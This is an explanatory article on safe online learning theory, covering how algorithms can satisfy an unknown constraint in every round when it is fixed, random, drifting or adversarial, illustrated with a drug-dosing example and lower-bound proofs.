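# Per-round safety when an unknown constraint drifts or is chosen by an adversary

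## What does it mean to be safe in every round under an unknown constraint?

Safe online learning is a branch of machine learning theory that studies algorithms making repeated decisions under a constraint that is unknown in advance. It grew out of online convex optimization, in which an algorithm, the learner, repeatedly picks a point from a known convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) and then incurs a loss that was unknown beforehand. The constrained version adds a second function that determines whether the chosen point was acceptable. The usual motivating applications are drug dosing, driving and robot control, where a good average does not make up for one disastrous decision. The strictest goal is therefore to satisfy the constraint in every round, including the early rounds, when the learner has almost no information about it. Whether an algorithm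 can do this depends heavily on how the constraint behaves over time.

### The order of events

Play lasts for T rounds, and each round t runs as follows:

1. The learner picks an action x_t from a known set.
2. A loss function f_t and a constraint function g_t take effect. The learner incurs the loss f_t(x_t), and the action is safe if g_t(x_t) ≤ 0.
3. The learner receives feedback about f_t and g_t, which it can use from round t+1 on.

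Neely and Yu (2017) set up the problem this way in *Online Convex Optimization with Time-Varying Constraints*, and much of the later work on changing constraints keeps the same order.

As an example of this protocol, let the action be a drug dose x between 0 and 1, measured as a fraction of the largest available dose. The loss is −x, so a higher dose does more good. The dose is safe when x ≤ c_t, where c_t is the highest dose the patient in round t can tolerate, so the constraint function is g_t(x) = x − c_t. If c_t is 0.6, a dose of 0.5 is safe but forgoes 0.1 of benefit, while a dose of 0.7 exceeds the limit by 0.1. Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, uses the same action set and loss to prove lower bounds. The medical interpretation comes from Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, where an action between 0 and 1 represents a dosage,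 and benefit and toxicity both increase with the dose.

If the learner saw c_t before setting the dose, it would give exactly c_t and the problem would be trivial. *Nested Convex-Body Chasing for Online Optimization with Evolving Feasible Sets* (Sarkar and Chakrabartty, 2026) studies sets of safe actions that only shrink, both when the learner sees the current set before acting and when it sees the set only afterwards. In the first case, the learner can always choose a point inside the set, but it must still keep the loss low without moving too much. In the second, the paper's algorithm maintains a point that satisfies every constraint seen so far, and each round it plays the point from the previous round. That older point can violate the newest constraint by an amount at most proportional to its distance from the updated point.

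Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, study an intermediate setting. A fixed but unknown function of the action and a context, such as a patient's weight, determines whether the action is safe. The set of safe actions may change abruptly from round to round, but only because the context changes, and the learner sees each context before it acts.

Feedback comes in two main forms. With exact feedback, the learner sees the round's constraint without error after acting; in the dosing example, it learns c_t. With noisy value feedback, it sees only g_t(x_t) plus a random error that averages zero. Since the learner knows its own dose, this gives it a noisy measurement of c_t. The value matters more than the gradient here. As Aggarwal points out, adding a constant to a constraint function leaves its gradient unchanged but changes which actions are safe, so a learner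 can know the gradient perfectly without knowing the limit.

Feedback also differs in how many actions it covers. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes full feedback, which gives the constraint value of every action, from bandit feedback, which gives only that of the chosen action. The distinction remains when the constraint's shape is unknown, but for dosing it disappears if values are exact, because c_t can be computed from a single value.

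### Safe with certainty, with high probability, or on average

Per-round safety means that g_t(x_t) ≤ 0 in every round. Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025) require this with certainty in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*. When the learner has only noisy readings, certainty is usually impossible, and the usual requirement is instead a high probability that every round is safe. Chaudhary and Kalathil (2021) give such a guarantee in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints*.

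The probability in a safety guarantee can apply to the whole run or to each round separately. Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh (2024), in *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints*, bound the chance that any of the T rounds is unsafe, say at 1% for the whole run. Dragazis and Pacchiano start from the condition that, in each round, the cost must stay below its threshold with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.01 and 1,000 rounds, that condition alone permits ten unsafe rounds on average. Dividing δ by T extends the guarantee to all rounds together. This requires only a modest increase in the reserve in their condition, because the reserve grows with the square root of log(1/δ).

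Noise also means different things in these two models. For a fixed constraint, Hutchinson and colleagues treat noise as error in the learner's measurement, and safety depends on the true value. In Dragazis and Pacchiano's model, the noise is part of the toxicity that the patient suffers.

Safety in expectation is a weaker guarantee than per-round safety, though it is useful for some purposes. It bounds only the expected value of g_t(x_t). If c_t is 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability, a dose of 0.5 has an expected constraint value of zero but is unsafe half the time. Dragazis and Pacchiano raise the same objection to limits on expected cost. When a larger action also makes the outcome more variable, as with a faster robot movement, a tolerable mean does not rule out a catastrophe in some round.

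### Three ways to add up violations

Many algorithms guarantee nothing about individual rounds and instead bound a total across rounds. Three such totals are in use, and their values can differ greatly for the same run.

- Final total violation is the plain sum of g_t(x_t) over all rounds, or zero if that sum is negative.
- Budget violation is the largest sum of g_t(x_t) over any stretch of consecutive rounds, or zero if no stretch has a positive sum.
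- Hard violation is the sum of max(0, g_t(x_t)), so that safe rounds contribute nothing and cannot cancel unsafe ones.

| Constraint values over T rounds (T even) | Final total | Budget violation | Hard violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, +1, −1, +1, … | 0 | 1 | T/2 |
| −1 for the first half, +1 for the second half | 0 | T/2 | T/2 |

The alternating sequence is Aggarwal's example. In dosing, −1 means a patient who could have tolerated the full dose got nothing, and +1 means a patient who could tolerate nothing got the full dose. Half of the patients receive a maximal overdose, yet the total is zero. Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, criticised the plain sum for this cancellation and instead bounded the sum of squared positive parts, which gives the most weight to large overshoots.

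Budget violation suits a different sort of constraint, such as a limit on energy or credit, where unused allowance can be saved for later. Aggarwal interprets it as the size of the reserve needed to cover overspending. The reserve works like a battery that starts full, drains when consumption exceeds the allowance and refills, up to its capacity, when consumption falls below it. The battery can meet every withdrawal if and only if its capacity is at least the budget violation. In the second row of the table, the savings from the first half do not help because a full battery cannot store them. Budget violation does not suit limits on doses, because withholding the drug from one patient does nothing for the next one.

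The final total never exceeds the budget violation, which never exceeds the hard violation. Because a single round counts as a stretch, the budget violation is also at least as large as the worst single overshoot. So budget violation and hard violation are each zero exactly when every round is safe. They can differ only if some round violates the constraint.

A small bound on total violation does not guarantee that every round is safe. Theorems in this field typically bound violation by a quantity that grows more slowly than T ("sublinear"), such as √T. Over 10,000 rounds, a hard violation of 100 could mean 100 full overdoses or an overshoot of 0.01 in every round. Even a constant bound allows an unsafe round. *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (2026) makes this point about systems that must refresh their data before a deadline, where constant cumulative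 violation can still mean a missed deadline. Its algorithm projects each decision onto the set of actions that are feasible in the current time slot, so that set must be available when the decision is made.

The same term can mean different quantities in different papers. "Cumulative constraint violation" means hard violation in Sarkar and Sinha (2025), *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*. In the stochastic setting of Yu, Lee and Lee (2026), *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, it means a sum in which negative values cancel positive ones. The "positive violation" of Stradi and colleagues takes the positive parts of expected constraint values. They use expected values because, with realised values, even the optimal strategy could accumulate violation in proportion to T.

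### Regret, and what to compare with

In the dosing example, a learner can stay safe by giving everyone a dose of zero, but it is harder to be both safe and useful. We measure usefulness by regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of some benchmark. A learner does well if its regret grows sublinearly with the number of rounds, because its average shortfall per round then goes to zero.

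Static regret compares the learner with the best fixed action that satisfies the constraint in every round. Dynamic regret compares it with the best safe action in each round, which may change between rounds. If c_t alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 over 100 rounds, the best fixed safe dose is 0.2, with a total benefit of 20. Giving each patient the best safe dose yields 50. A learner that always gives 0.2 therefore has a static regret of zero and a dynamic regret of 30.

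Static regret makes sense only if some fixed action is safe in every round, an assumption called common feasibility. The assumption holds for a one-sided limit on a drug dose, such as x ≤ c_t, because a dose of zero is always safe. It can fail if too low a dose is also dangerous. If the safe range is 0.1 to 0.3 for one patient and 0.6 to 0.8 for the next, no single dose is safe for both, even though each patient has a safe dose. Hamoud and colleagues use dynamic regret because making one fixed action satisfy changing constraints would require much stronger assumptions.

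Another possible benchmark is the best fixed action that has to be safe only on average over the run, which is 0.5 in the alternating example. *Risk-Aware Algorithms for Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Sun, Dey and Kapoor, 2016) adapts an earlier impossibility result to show that this benchmark is too strong when constraints are arbitrary, even if the learner also has to meet the constraint only on average.

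Two further assumptions require a safety margin G > 0, meaning that in every round some action satisfies g_t(x) ≤ −G. This is a form of Slater's condition from optimization theory. Neely and Yu require one fixed action to have this margin in all rounds, which implies common feasibility. Hamoud and colleagues let the action differ from round to round, which does not imply common feasibility. For example, the two patients with the narrow ranges each have a dose that lies 0.1 inside their limits, but no dose is within both patients' limits.

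A margin guarantees that safe actions exist but doesn't identify them. Since the first action comes before any feedback, the learner also needs a known safe starting action. Sridharan and Yoo state that learning without violations is impossible unless the learner receives an initial set of safe actions. In dosing, this set can come from the model. Dragazis and Pacchiano start with a zero dose, which causes zero toxicity, and use known bounds on the patient data and toxicity parameters to extend it to a small interval of safe doses.

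### Four kinds of constraint sequence

Nothing so far limits how g_t may depend on t, and the available guarantees differ mainly in this respect.

The constraint may be fixed, so that every patient has the same limit c and each round gives a noisy reading of it. This is the setting of Chaudhary and Kalathil and of the main results of Hutchinson and colleagues. Old readings stay relevant, so the learner can combine them into a confidence set, a range that contains the true constraint with high probability.

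Alternatively, nature may draw each constraint independently from one unknown distribution, as in *Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints* (2017). The learner can then estimate the distribution from past rounds, but still can't know the next draw. If c_t is 0.3 or 0.7 with equal chance, no amount of data can guarantee that a dose of 0.5 is safe for the next patient. Regret is also usually measured against a different benchmark, the best dose that is safe in expectation. Yu and colleagues stress that an algorithm may keep up with the best dose that is safe in every round and still fall behind this benchmark. In the example, those doses are 0.3 and 0.5, so the algorithm may fall behind by 0.2 per round.

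When a constraint drifts slowly, a known drift cap δ bounds how much g_t can differ from g_{t−1} at any action. For dosing, this means that the limit c_t moves by at most δ per round. The total variation, which is the sum over rounds of the largest change at any action, is then at most δT. Even with δ = 0.001, the limit can still fall from 0.8 to 0.3 in 500 rounds, and a reading from the start of that period would be badly misleading at the end.

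Finally, the sequence may be adversarial, in which case a guarantee must hold for every sequence the rules permit. The adversary represents the worst case, and there need not be an actual opponent. An oblivious adversary chooses the whole sequence in advance, while an adaptive one reacts to what the learner does. Sarkar and Sinha let the adversary choose g_t after observing x_t, and note that the learner then cannot be expected to satisfy the constraint in every round. Aggarwal's adversary may also react to the current action, but not to the current measurement noise.

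Regret is harder to interpret against an adaptive adversary. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, observe that ordinary regret evaluates the benchmark on the functions that the learner's actions provoked. Suppose that all dose limits are 0.9, except that a first dose above 0.5 lowers every later limit to 0.1. A learner that gives 0.6 first and 0.1 from then on has a static regret of −0.5, which looks excellent. Had it given 0.5 throughout, it would have been safe and gained almost five times as much over a long run. Arora and colleagues propose policy regret, which compares the learner's losses with those that would have followed from playing the benchmark all along, and they prove that no learner can keep it sublinear against every adaptive adversary. Work on constrained learning mostly keeps the ordinary definition. Aggarwal states explicitly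 that the benchmark faces the constraints that actually occurred, even if different actions would have led to different constraints.

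## Why do most guarantees assume that the constraint stays fixed?

A learner with noisy feedback has to combine many readings, which makes sense only if they all describe the same constraint. This is the most obvious reason why methods assume a fixed constraint. Hamoud and colleagues note that safety methods have traditionally assumed an environment that is either constant or random in a way that does not change over time. Less obviously, standard methods also depend on this assumption when they keep using actions that passed an earlier safety check, and when they fall back on one known action that has to stay safe throughout.

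### How Optimistically Safe OCO works

Hutchinson and colleagues' algorithm, Optimistically Safe OCO (online convex optimization), is a good example of the standard method. The constraint is linear, Ax ≤ b. The learner knows the limits b but not the matrix A, which never changes. An adversary may choose the loss functions in response to the learner's past actions. After each round, the learner sees the full loss function and a noisy reading of the constraint values at its action x_t, given by y_t = Ax_t + ε_t.

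To put the dosing example in this form, let a dose x have toxicity ax, where a is unknown, and let the patient tolerate a toxicity of at most 1. The highest safe dose is c = 1/a, so if a = 2, the limit is 0.5. In this version, larger doses give better information about a because the toxicity grows with the dose while the noise does not, and a dose of zero gives none.

At the start, the learner knows a bound on the noise in the readings and an upper bound on the size of A. It also knows that the zero action satisfies every constraint with room to spare. With one drug, the algorithm works as follows.

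1. It estimates a by least squares: â = (Σ x_s y_s)/V, where V = λ + Σ x_s². The sums run over past rounds, and the positive constant λ stabilises the estimate when data are scarce.
2. It bounds the error. With probability at least 1 − p, the true toxicity of every dose x lies within w(x) = βx/√V of the estimate âx, in all rounds at once. The factor β depends on the noise level and the bound on a, and it grows very slowly with time.
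3. It forms two sets of doses. The inner set contains the doses with âx + w(x) ≤ 1, which are safe even if the error is as bad as the bound allows. The outer set contains those with âx − w(x) ≤ 1, which may be safe.
4. An ordinary online learning algorithm picks a dose x̃ from the outer set. The learner multiplies x̃ by the largest factor γ ≤ 1 that brings it into the inner set, and gives the dose γx̃.

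Suppose â = 2 and β/√V = 0.5, so a lies between 1.5 and 2.5. Doses up to 1/2.5 = 0.4 are in the inner set and doses up to 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67 are in the outer set. If the optimistic choice is 0.67, the learner scales it by 0.6 and gives 0.4. If a really is 2, the patient could have tolerated 0.5, so caution reduces the benefit by 0.1 in this round.

With one drug, the learner could have given the largest dose in the inner set, but scaling matters when there are several. Suppose the learner has mostly given drug A, so the inner set allows plenty of A but very little of drug B. A learner that only optimised within the inner set might keep giving A and never find out that B is better. In Optimistically Safe OCO, the outer set still includes large doses of B. When the learner picks such a dose and scales it down, the proportions of the two drugs stay the same, so the next reading gives information about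 the mixture that looked promising.

The safety proof is short. If the error bound holds, every action in the inner set satisfies the true constraint, and the learner plays only actions from that set.

The regret has two parts, one of which comes from scaling back the dose. If x̃ is in the outer set, its estimated toxicity minus w is at most 1, so its estimated toxicity plus w is at most 1 + 2w. Multiplying the dose by 1/(1 + 2w) is therefore always enough to bring it into the inner set. In the example, w is 0.33, which gives the factor of 0.6. Every dose adds to V, so if doses stay at roughly the same size, w shrinks like 1/√t, and this part of the regret is of order √T over T rounds. The same holds with several drugs, because trying an uncertain mixture reduces the uncertainty about it.

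The other part is the regret of the optimistic choices themselves. The outer set contains every truly safe action, including the best fixed one, so an ordinary algorithm with regret of order √T on the outer set also has regret of that order against the best fixed safe action. Together, the two parts give a regret of order d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of dimensions. With probability at least 1 − 2p, this regret bound holds and no round violates the constraint.

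Chaudhary and Kalathil had earlier obtained regret of order T^(2/3) for the same problem by using a separate exploration phase. A phase of n rounds adds regret of up to order n, and the remaining estimation error of about 1/√n adds about T/√n over the rest of the run. The sum is smallest when n is about T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T is 1,000. In simulations with two-dimensional actions, Hutchinson and colleagues' algorithm had lower regret than Chaudhary and Kalathil's and never violated the fixed constraint. The algorithm from *Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints*, which limits only total violation, had the lowest regret but violated the constraint considerably.

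### Where the fixed constraint comes in

The least-squares estimate ignores the order of the readings. Shuffling the past rounds would not change â, and a reading from round 1 counts as much as one from the previous round if the doses were equally large. V also never decreases, so apart from the slow growth of β, the learner only becomes more certain. The √T regret depends on this. If old readings lost their value, w would stop shrinking and caution would add regret at a constant rate.

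The learner also relies on an action staying safe once it has passed the check. Optimistically Safe OCO recomputes its estimate and its two sets only when V has doubled (with several dimensions, when the determinant of the corresponding matrix has doubled), which divides the run into at most 4d log T phases. With one drug and 10,000 rounds, there are at most 36 phases, so at least one lasts more than 270 rounds, and the learner relies throughout it on a safety check made when the phase began.

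*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) makes this reliance on a fixed constraint explicit. Its algorithm, SafeOpt-MC, tunes the control parameters of a robot, such as a quadrotor, without ever trying an unsafe setting. It models each constraint as a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an error range at every setting. After each experiment, it keeps only the overlap between the new error range and all the earlier ones, so the set of settings certified as safe can never shrink. If a certified setting has enough slack, and the constraint function cannot change too steeply between settings, then nearby settings must be safe too, and these can certify their own neighbours. If the constraint moved, one outdated certificate could therefore invalidate a chain of later ones.

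Berkenkamp and colleagues also give a more practical version without the intersection and show that the safety guarantee still holds. But that version also learns about one fixed function from all past experiments. Hamoud and colleagues point out that when constraints change, an action that was feasible in one round may not be feasible in the next. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) warns that carrying over the previous safe set can lead to unsafe decisions, and subtracts a margin from it instead.

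Finally, the known safe action, which is the zero action in Optimistically Safe OCO, lets the learner play the first round safely, guarantees that the inner set is never empty, and is the point towards which the learner scales its optimistic choices. The regret bound also depends on this action's slack, because the learner may have to scale back more when the slack is smaller. Aggarwal shows that a known action exactly on the boundary is not enough when readings are noisy, even if the constraint is fixed and linear.

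Other algorithms rely more heavily on the known action. When the certified slack of its safe action is too small, the algorithm in *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2026) plays that action repeatedly until the estimate improves. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) requires every action to earn at least a set fraction of the reward of a baseline, such as an established treatment. When its learner has too little information, it plays the baseline mixed with a small random component. A zero dose would stay safe under any change in an upper limit, but if there is also a lower limit, a change in the safe range can make the fallback unsafe.

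### The same assumption in bandit problems

In bandit problems, the learner sees only the loss or reward of the action it chose. Work on safe bandits uses the same kind of confidence set and also assumes that the unknown constraint stays fixed.

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) considers a case where one unknown vector determines both the loss and the constraint. The learner never observes the constraint value and has to infer it from the losses. It begins with random actions from a small set that is safe for every vector of the permitted size. It then computes a confidence set for the vector and plays only actions that are safe for every vector in that set. The regret bound is of order √T if the best safe action has some slack and the learner knows how much, and of order T^(2/3) if that action lies exactly on the boundary. Dosing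 is an example of the second case, because the best dose is the limit itself.

Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, let the available actions change in every round but keep the vector that determines their costs fixed. Their algorithm chooses only from the inner set, and it exaggerates its optimism about rewards to make up for the good actions that this set may exclude. Its regret is of order √T times a factor that grows with (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀), where r₀ and c₀ are the reward and cost of the known safe action, 1 is the largest possible reward and τ is the cost threshold. Learning is therefore slow if the known safe action has a low reward and a cost close to the threshold.

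Pacchiano and colleagues also point out that high-probability safety is impossible if the actions are separate options with unrelated costs. Playing the safe option reveals nothing about the others, so the learner would have to risk a violation to learn about them. The learner needs some structure, such as linearity, that makes a reading at one action informative about another. Similarly, a fixed constraint makes a reading from one round informative about the next.

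### What happens when the limit drifts

In the simpler form of the dosing example, x ≤ c_t, the limit could start at 1 and fall by 0.001 per round. Each round would give one reading of c_t, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. A learner designed for a fixed limit would average all readings so far and subtract three standard errors to be safe.

After 1,000 readings, the statistical error of the average is 0.1/√1000, or about 0.003. The limits behind those readings ranged from 1 to 0.001, so their average is about 0.5. The next patient's limit is zero, so the average is too high by 0.5, or about 158 standard errors, and the learner gives that patient a dose of 0.49.

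The table follows the same learner over time, leaving out the random fluctuation of the average.

| Readings so far | Three standard errors | Dose the learner considers safe | Actual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.042 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 300 | 0.017 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.49 | 0.00 |

At first, the learner is safe because its allowance for noise is large. But as readings accumulate, the allowance shrinks and the average's lag grows in proportion to their number. After about 71 readings the lag exceeds the allowance, and from then on the dose is typically unsafe. Subtracting five standard errors instead of three only postpones this to about 100 readings. If the limit's maximum speed were known, the learner could average only recent readings, but its random error would be larger.

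Intersecting the error ranges, as in SafeOpt-MC, would do even more harm in this example. The lower end of the range peaks at about 0.93 after about 45 readings, and the intersection would keep it there. The dose would stay at 0.93 while the limit kept falling, so it would become unsafe after about 67 readings. After about 180 readings, and more than a hundred overdoses, the new range would lie entirely below 0.93. The intersection would then be empty, and the learner could conclude that something was wrong.

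A plot of the 1,000 readings would show the trend immediately, and their spread is about three times what the noise can explain. But the width of the error bound in Optimistically Safe OCO, βx/√V, depends on the doses given, the assumed noise level and the number of rounds, not on how well the readings fit the model. Two runs with the same doses have equally narrow ranges, even if the readings are stable in one and falling steadily in the other.

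The theorem behind the bound requires each reading's error to average zero given everything that happened before, and drift violates this condition. If the learner treats a falling limit as a fixed limit plus noise, the "noise" includes a contribution from the drift that is positive in early rounds and negative in later ones, so the errors do not cancel as the theorem requires.

### When every round has its own random limit

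A constraint can also change in every round without violating this condition. Suppose each round's constraint is an independent draw from one distribution. Hutchinson and colleagues extend their algorithm to this case by writing each round's constraint as the average constraint plus a deviation. The learner picks its action before the draw, and the draw does not depend on the past, so the deviation averages zero whatever the learner has done. The algorithm can therefore treat the deviation as measurement noise, and the earlier proof still applies with the average constraint in place of the fixed one.

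The resulting guarantee also ensures safety only on average, with E[g_t(x_t)] ≤ 0 in every round. The expected regret is again of order √T, now measured against the best fixed action that is safe on average. Even the known safe action only has to be safe on average, so in some applications this fallback could be unsafe in individual rounds.

If a coin flip decides whether each patient's limit is 0.4 or 0.6, a dose of 0.5 is safe on average but too high for half of the patients. The chance that ten patients in a row tolerate it is about one in a thousand.

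Learning reduces safety here because the learner's increasingly accurate estimate is of the average limit, while a dose is safe for every patient only if it doesn't exceed the lower limit. Suppose the learner again averages the limits it has seen and subtracts three standard errors. The standard deviation of the limit is 0.1, so after n readings the dose is typically 0.5 − 0.3/√n. For up to nine readings this is at most 0.4, which everyone tolerates. With more readings the dose rises above 0.4, and about half of the patients receive too much. As the dose approaches 0.5, each overshoot approaches 0.1, and the hard violation grows by about 0.05 per round.

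Hutchinson and colleagues use tightening in this setting for a different purpose. The error bound can fail with a small probability, and a large violation in that case could push the expected value above zero. To prevent this, their algorithm keeps a reserve m equal to the known action's slack divided by T, which adds only a constant to the total regret. With an average limit of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the reserve is 0.00005, which is far too small to absorb swings of 0.1.

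Dragazis and Pacchiano use a reserve meant to absorb such variation. For the coin flip, a comparable reserve at a probability of 99% per round would be 0.1 × √(2 log 100), or about 0.30, which leaves a dose of 0.20. This dose is safe for everyone but needlessly low, because the formula uses only a general bound on the noise. A learner given the two possible limits would choose 0.4. Both doses fall short of the average-safe benchmark of 0.5 in every round. Dragazis and Pacchiano avoid this problem by comparing their learner with the best dose that keeps the same reserve. However, the reserve covers only variation around the expected toxicity, which their learner still estimates by pooling all informative past rounds. A steady drift in the underlying parameters could therefore distort this estimate in the same way as the falling limit above.

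## What becomes impossible when the constraint can change after the learner has acted?

Even exact feedback would not remove all of these difficulties, because the learner has to choose each dose before c_t takes effect, and the limit may have changed since the last observation. Several papers give this as a reason for seeking a weaker guarantee or adding assumptions. Sun and colleagues state that satisfying an adversarial constraint exactly in every round is impossible, and they limit the average violation instead. *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Dynamic Network Resource Allocation* (2017) does the same because the learner sees the constraint only after deciding. Hamoud and colleagues keep the goal of per-round safety but assume slow change, since a large abrupt change could make safety impossible to guarantee.

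How much is impossible depends on which changes can occur. For the dosing example, a few short proofs determine this almost exactly. They all assume exact feedback, but their lower bounds also hold for a learner with poorer feedback. Noise may cause such a learner further losses, as Aggarwal shows with the same actions and loss.

### Two sequences with the same past

Each proof compares two constraint sequences that are identical before some round s and differ in round s, with the same losses in both cases. The learner has seen only rounds 1 to s−1 when it picks x_s, so it must pick the same action in both cases or, if it randomises, draw x_s from the same distribution.

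A learner that is certain to be safe must therefore pick an x_s that is safe under both versions of g_s. If it only has to be safe with probability at least 1 − p, x_s can be unsafe with probability at most p under each version. This holds for any algorithm, however much data or computing power it has, because the data are the same under both versions.

A learner that must stay safe in every round loses reward even when the constraint never changes, because it has to avoid good actions that a change could have made unsafe.

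### When no action is safe in both cases

Suppose a dose can be dangerous because it is too low or too high. Some patients need a dose between 0 and 0.4, and others need one between 0.6 and 1. The constraint function is |x| − 0.4 for low-type patients and |x − 1| − 0.4 for high-type patients. A fair coin determines each patient's type, and the learner finds out the type only after giving the dose.

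For a dose x between 0 and 1, the constraint value is x − 0.4 for a low-type patient and 0.6 − x for a high-type one. The two types are equally likely, so the expected constraint value is 0.1 whatever the dose. The expected overshoot, which counts negative values as zero, is at least as large, so every learner has an expected hard violation of at least 0.1T over T rounds. No dose is safe for both types, so each patient receives an unsafe dose with probability at least one half, and the chance that twenty patients in a row all receive safe doses is at most one in a million.

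Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization*, point out that per-round safety is impossible if some rounds have no safe action. In the coin-flip example, every patient does have a safe dose, which is 0 for one type and 1 for the other. That dose is 0.4 inside the limit, so Hamoud and colleagues' margin condition holds with G = 0.4, but the learner can't tell which type it is treating.

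Letting safe rounds cancel unsafe ones would not help either. The expected value of g_t(x_t) is itself 0.1, so the final total violation and the budget violation also grow by at least 0.1 per round in expectation. This is one reason why work on arbitrary constraints usually assumes common feasibility. (The earlier theorem that Sun and colleagues adapt, by Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, concerns the choice of benchmark.)

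Common feasibility is not enough for per-round safety if the learner doesn't know which action is safe. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the first patient's constraint is x ≤ 1/3 or x ≥ 2/3. Either way, one third of the original range remains safe. A second coin flip narrows that third in the same way, so x ≤ 1/3 is followed by either x ≤ 1/9 or x ≥ 2/9, and so on for later patients. No dose satisfies both possible constraints in a round, so each patient again receives an unsafe dose with probability at least one half. Yet after any number of rounds, there is an interval of doses that would have been safe for everyone. Sun and colleagues assume common feasibility, and this example shows that their impossibility statement holds under that assumption.

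The harm is much smaller in this case, though. A learner that stays within the remaining interval overshoots by at most two thirds of its length. The interval shrinks by a factor of three each round, so the hard violation, which is the sum of the overshoots, is at most 1, even though at least about half of the patients receive an unsafe dose.

### When the learner knows a safe action

With only an upper limit on the dose, the learner can always stay safe by giving nothing, but it may have to give up almost all of the benefit. Suppose the limit is 1 and may drop permanently to 0 at any time, including before the first round, or never drop. Consider a learner that is safe in all rounds with probability at least 1 − p on every such sequence of limits.

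1. Pick any round s. Compare the sequence in which the limit always stays at 1 with the one in which it drops to 0 in round s. They agree before round s, so x_s has the same distribution in both.
2. If the limit drops in round s, every positive dose in that round is unsafe. The chance that x_s is positive is therefore at most p.
3. The same must be true if the limit never drops. Since no dose exceeds 1, the expected dose in round s is at most p.
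4. This argument works for every s. If the limit never drops, the learner's expected total benefit is therefore at most pT, while a fixed dose of 1 would have been safe throughout and earned T.

The expected regret is thus at least (1 − p)T when the drop never comes. With 1,000 patients and p = 1%, the learner loses on average at least 990 of the 1,000 available units of benefit. This bound cannot be raised, because one learner attains it exactly. That learner chooses once at random, before the first patient, giving everyone the full dose with probability p and giving everyone nothing otherwise.

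A safety margin hardly changes this result. If the limit can drop to 0.1 but no lower, a dose of zero is always safe with at least 0.1 to spare, which is the kind of fixed action that Neely and Yu require. By the same argument, the learner can exceed a dose of 0.1 with probability at most p in each round, so its expected regret is at least 0.9(1 − p)T.

If a single unsafe round were tolerated, a learner could give the first patient nothing and each later patient the previous patient's limit. If the limit never dropped, its regret would be 1 instead of at least 990. If the limit did drop, only the patient in that round could receive an overdose, because the learner sees the new limit straight afterwards. Nearly all of the regret therefore comes from having to rule out one overdose whose timing is unknown.

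### When only the total change is limited

The limit in the last example could change by its full value at once. A milder assumption is that the learner knows a bound V on the total variation, which is the sum of the sizes of the limit's changes. Suppose the limit starts at 1 and V is at most 1.

As long as the limit has not moved, the entire budget V is unused, and the limit could drop to 1 − V in the next round. A learner that must be certain of safety therefore can't exceed a dose of 1 − V. If the limit stays at 1 for the whole run, the learner loses at least V in every round after the first, or at least V(T − 1) in total. If the learner may exceed the limit with probability p, the expected loss is at least (1 − p)V(T − 1).

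With a change budget of V = 0.1 and 1,000 patients, a learner that guards against a drop of 0.1 loses about 100 units of benefit, even if the limit never moves. If earlier changes have used up v of the budget, the learner must still keep the dose at least V − v below the last limit. A drop from 1 to 0.9 in round 500 would use up the whole budget, so the learner could then safely give the full 0.9. That was also the highest safe dose before the drop, so the dose stays the same, and the learner stops losing benefit only because the patients' limit has fallen to 0.9.

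Changing losses are much easier to deal with. Suppose that the constraint is fixed and known, and that the learner always plays the action that minimised the previous loss function. Let Δ_t be the largest difference between f_t and f_{t−1} at any action, and let x_t* be the best action in round t. Then:

f_t(x_t) ≤ f_{t−1}(x_t) + Δ_t ≤ f_{t−1}(x_t*) + Δ_t ≤ f_t(x_t*) + 2Δ_t

The middle step holds because x_t minimises f_{t−1}, so the dynamic regret is at most twice the total variation of the losses, plus whatever the learner loses in the first round. Jadbabaie, Rakhlin and colleagues (2015), in *Online Optimization*, call a bound of this order trivial when feedback is exact. The learner loses at most 0.2 if a loss function shifts once by 0.1, but about 100 if a constraint might have shifted by the same amount.

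Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013) prove in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* that, even with noisy feedback, sublinear dynamic regret is possible exactly when the variation budget for the losses grows more slowly than T. An example from *Tracking Slowly Moving Clairvoyant* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) shows why a larger budget is too much. The loss in round t is (x − ε_t)²/2, where ε_t is σ or −σ with equal probability. The learner can't predict the sign, so its expected regret is at least σ²/2 per round.

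A budget of √T is small enough for losses, but for constraints even a constant budget V leads to regret proportional to T, so V would have to shrink towards zero as T grows. This is because a change in the loss adds to the learner's regret once, after it happens. To be safe in every round, the learner has to guard against a possible change in the constraint beforehand, which adds to its regret in every round in which the change could come.

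Jadbabaie and colleagues note that a variation budget doesn't specify how the changes are distributed over time. Their algorithm handles both gradual change and sudden switches in the losses, but no algorithm can make up for not knowing this distribution when safety is required in every round.

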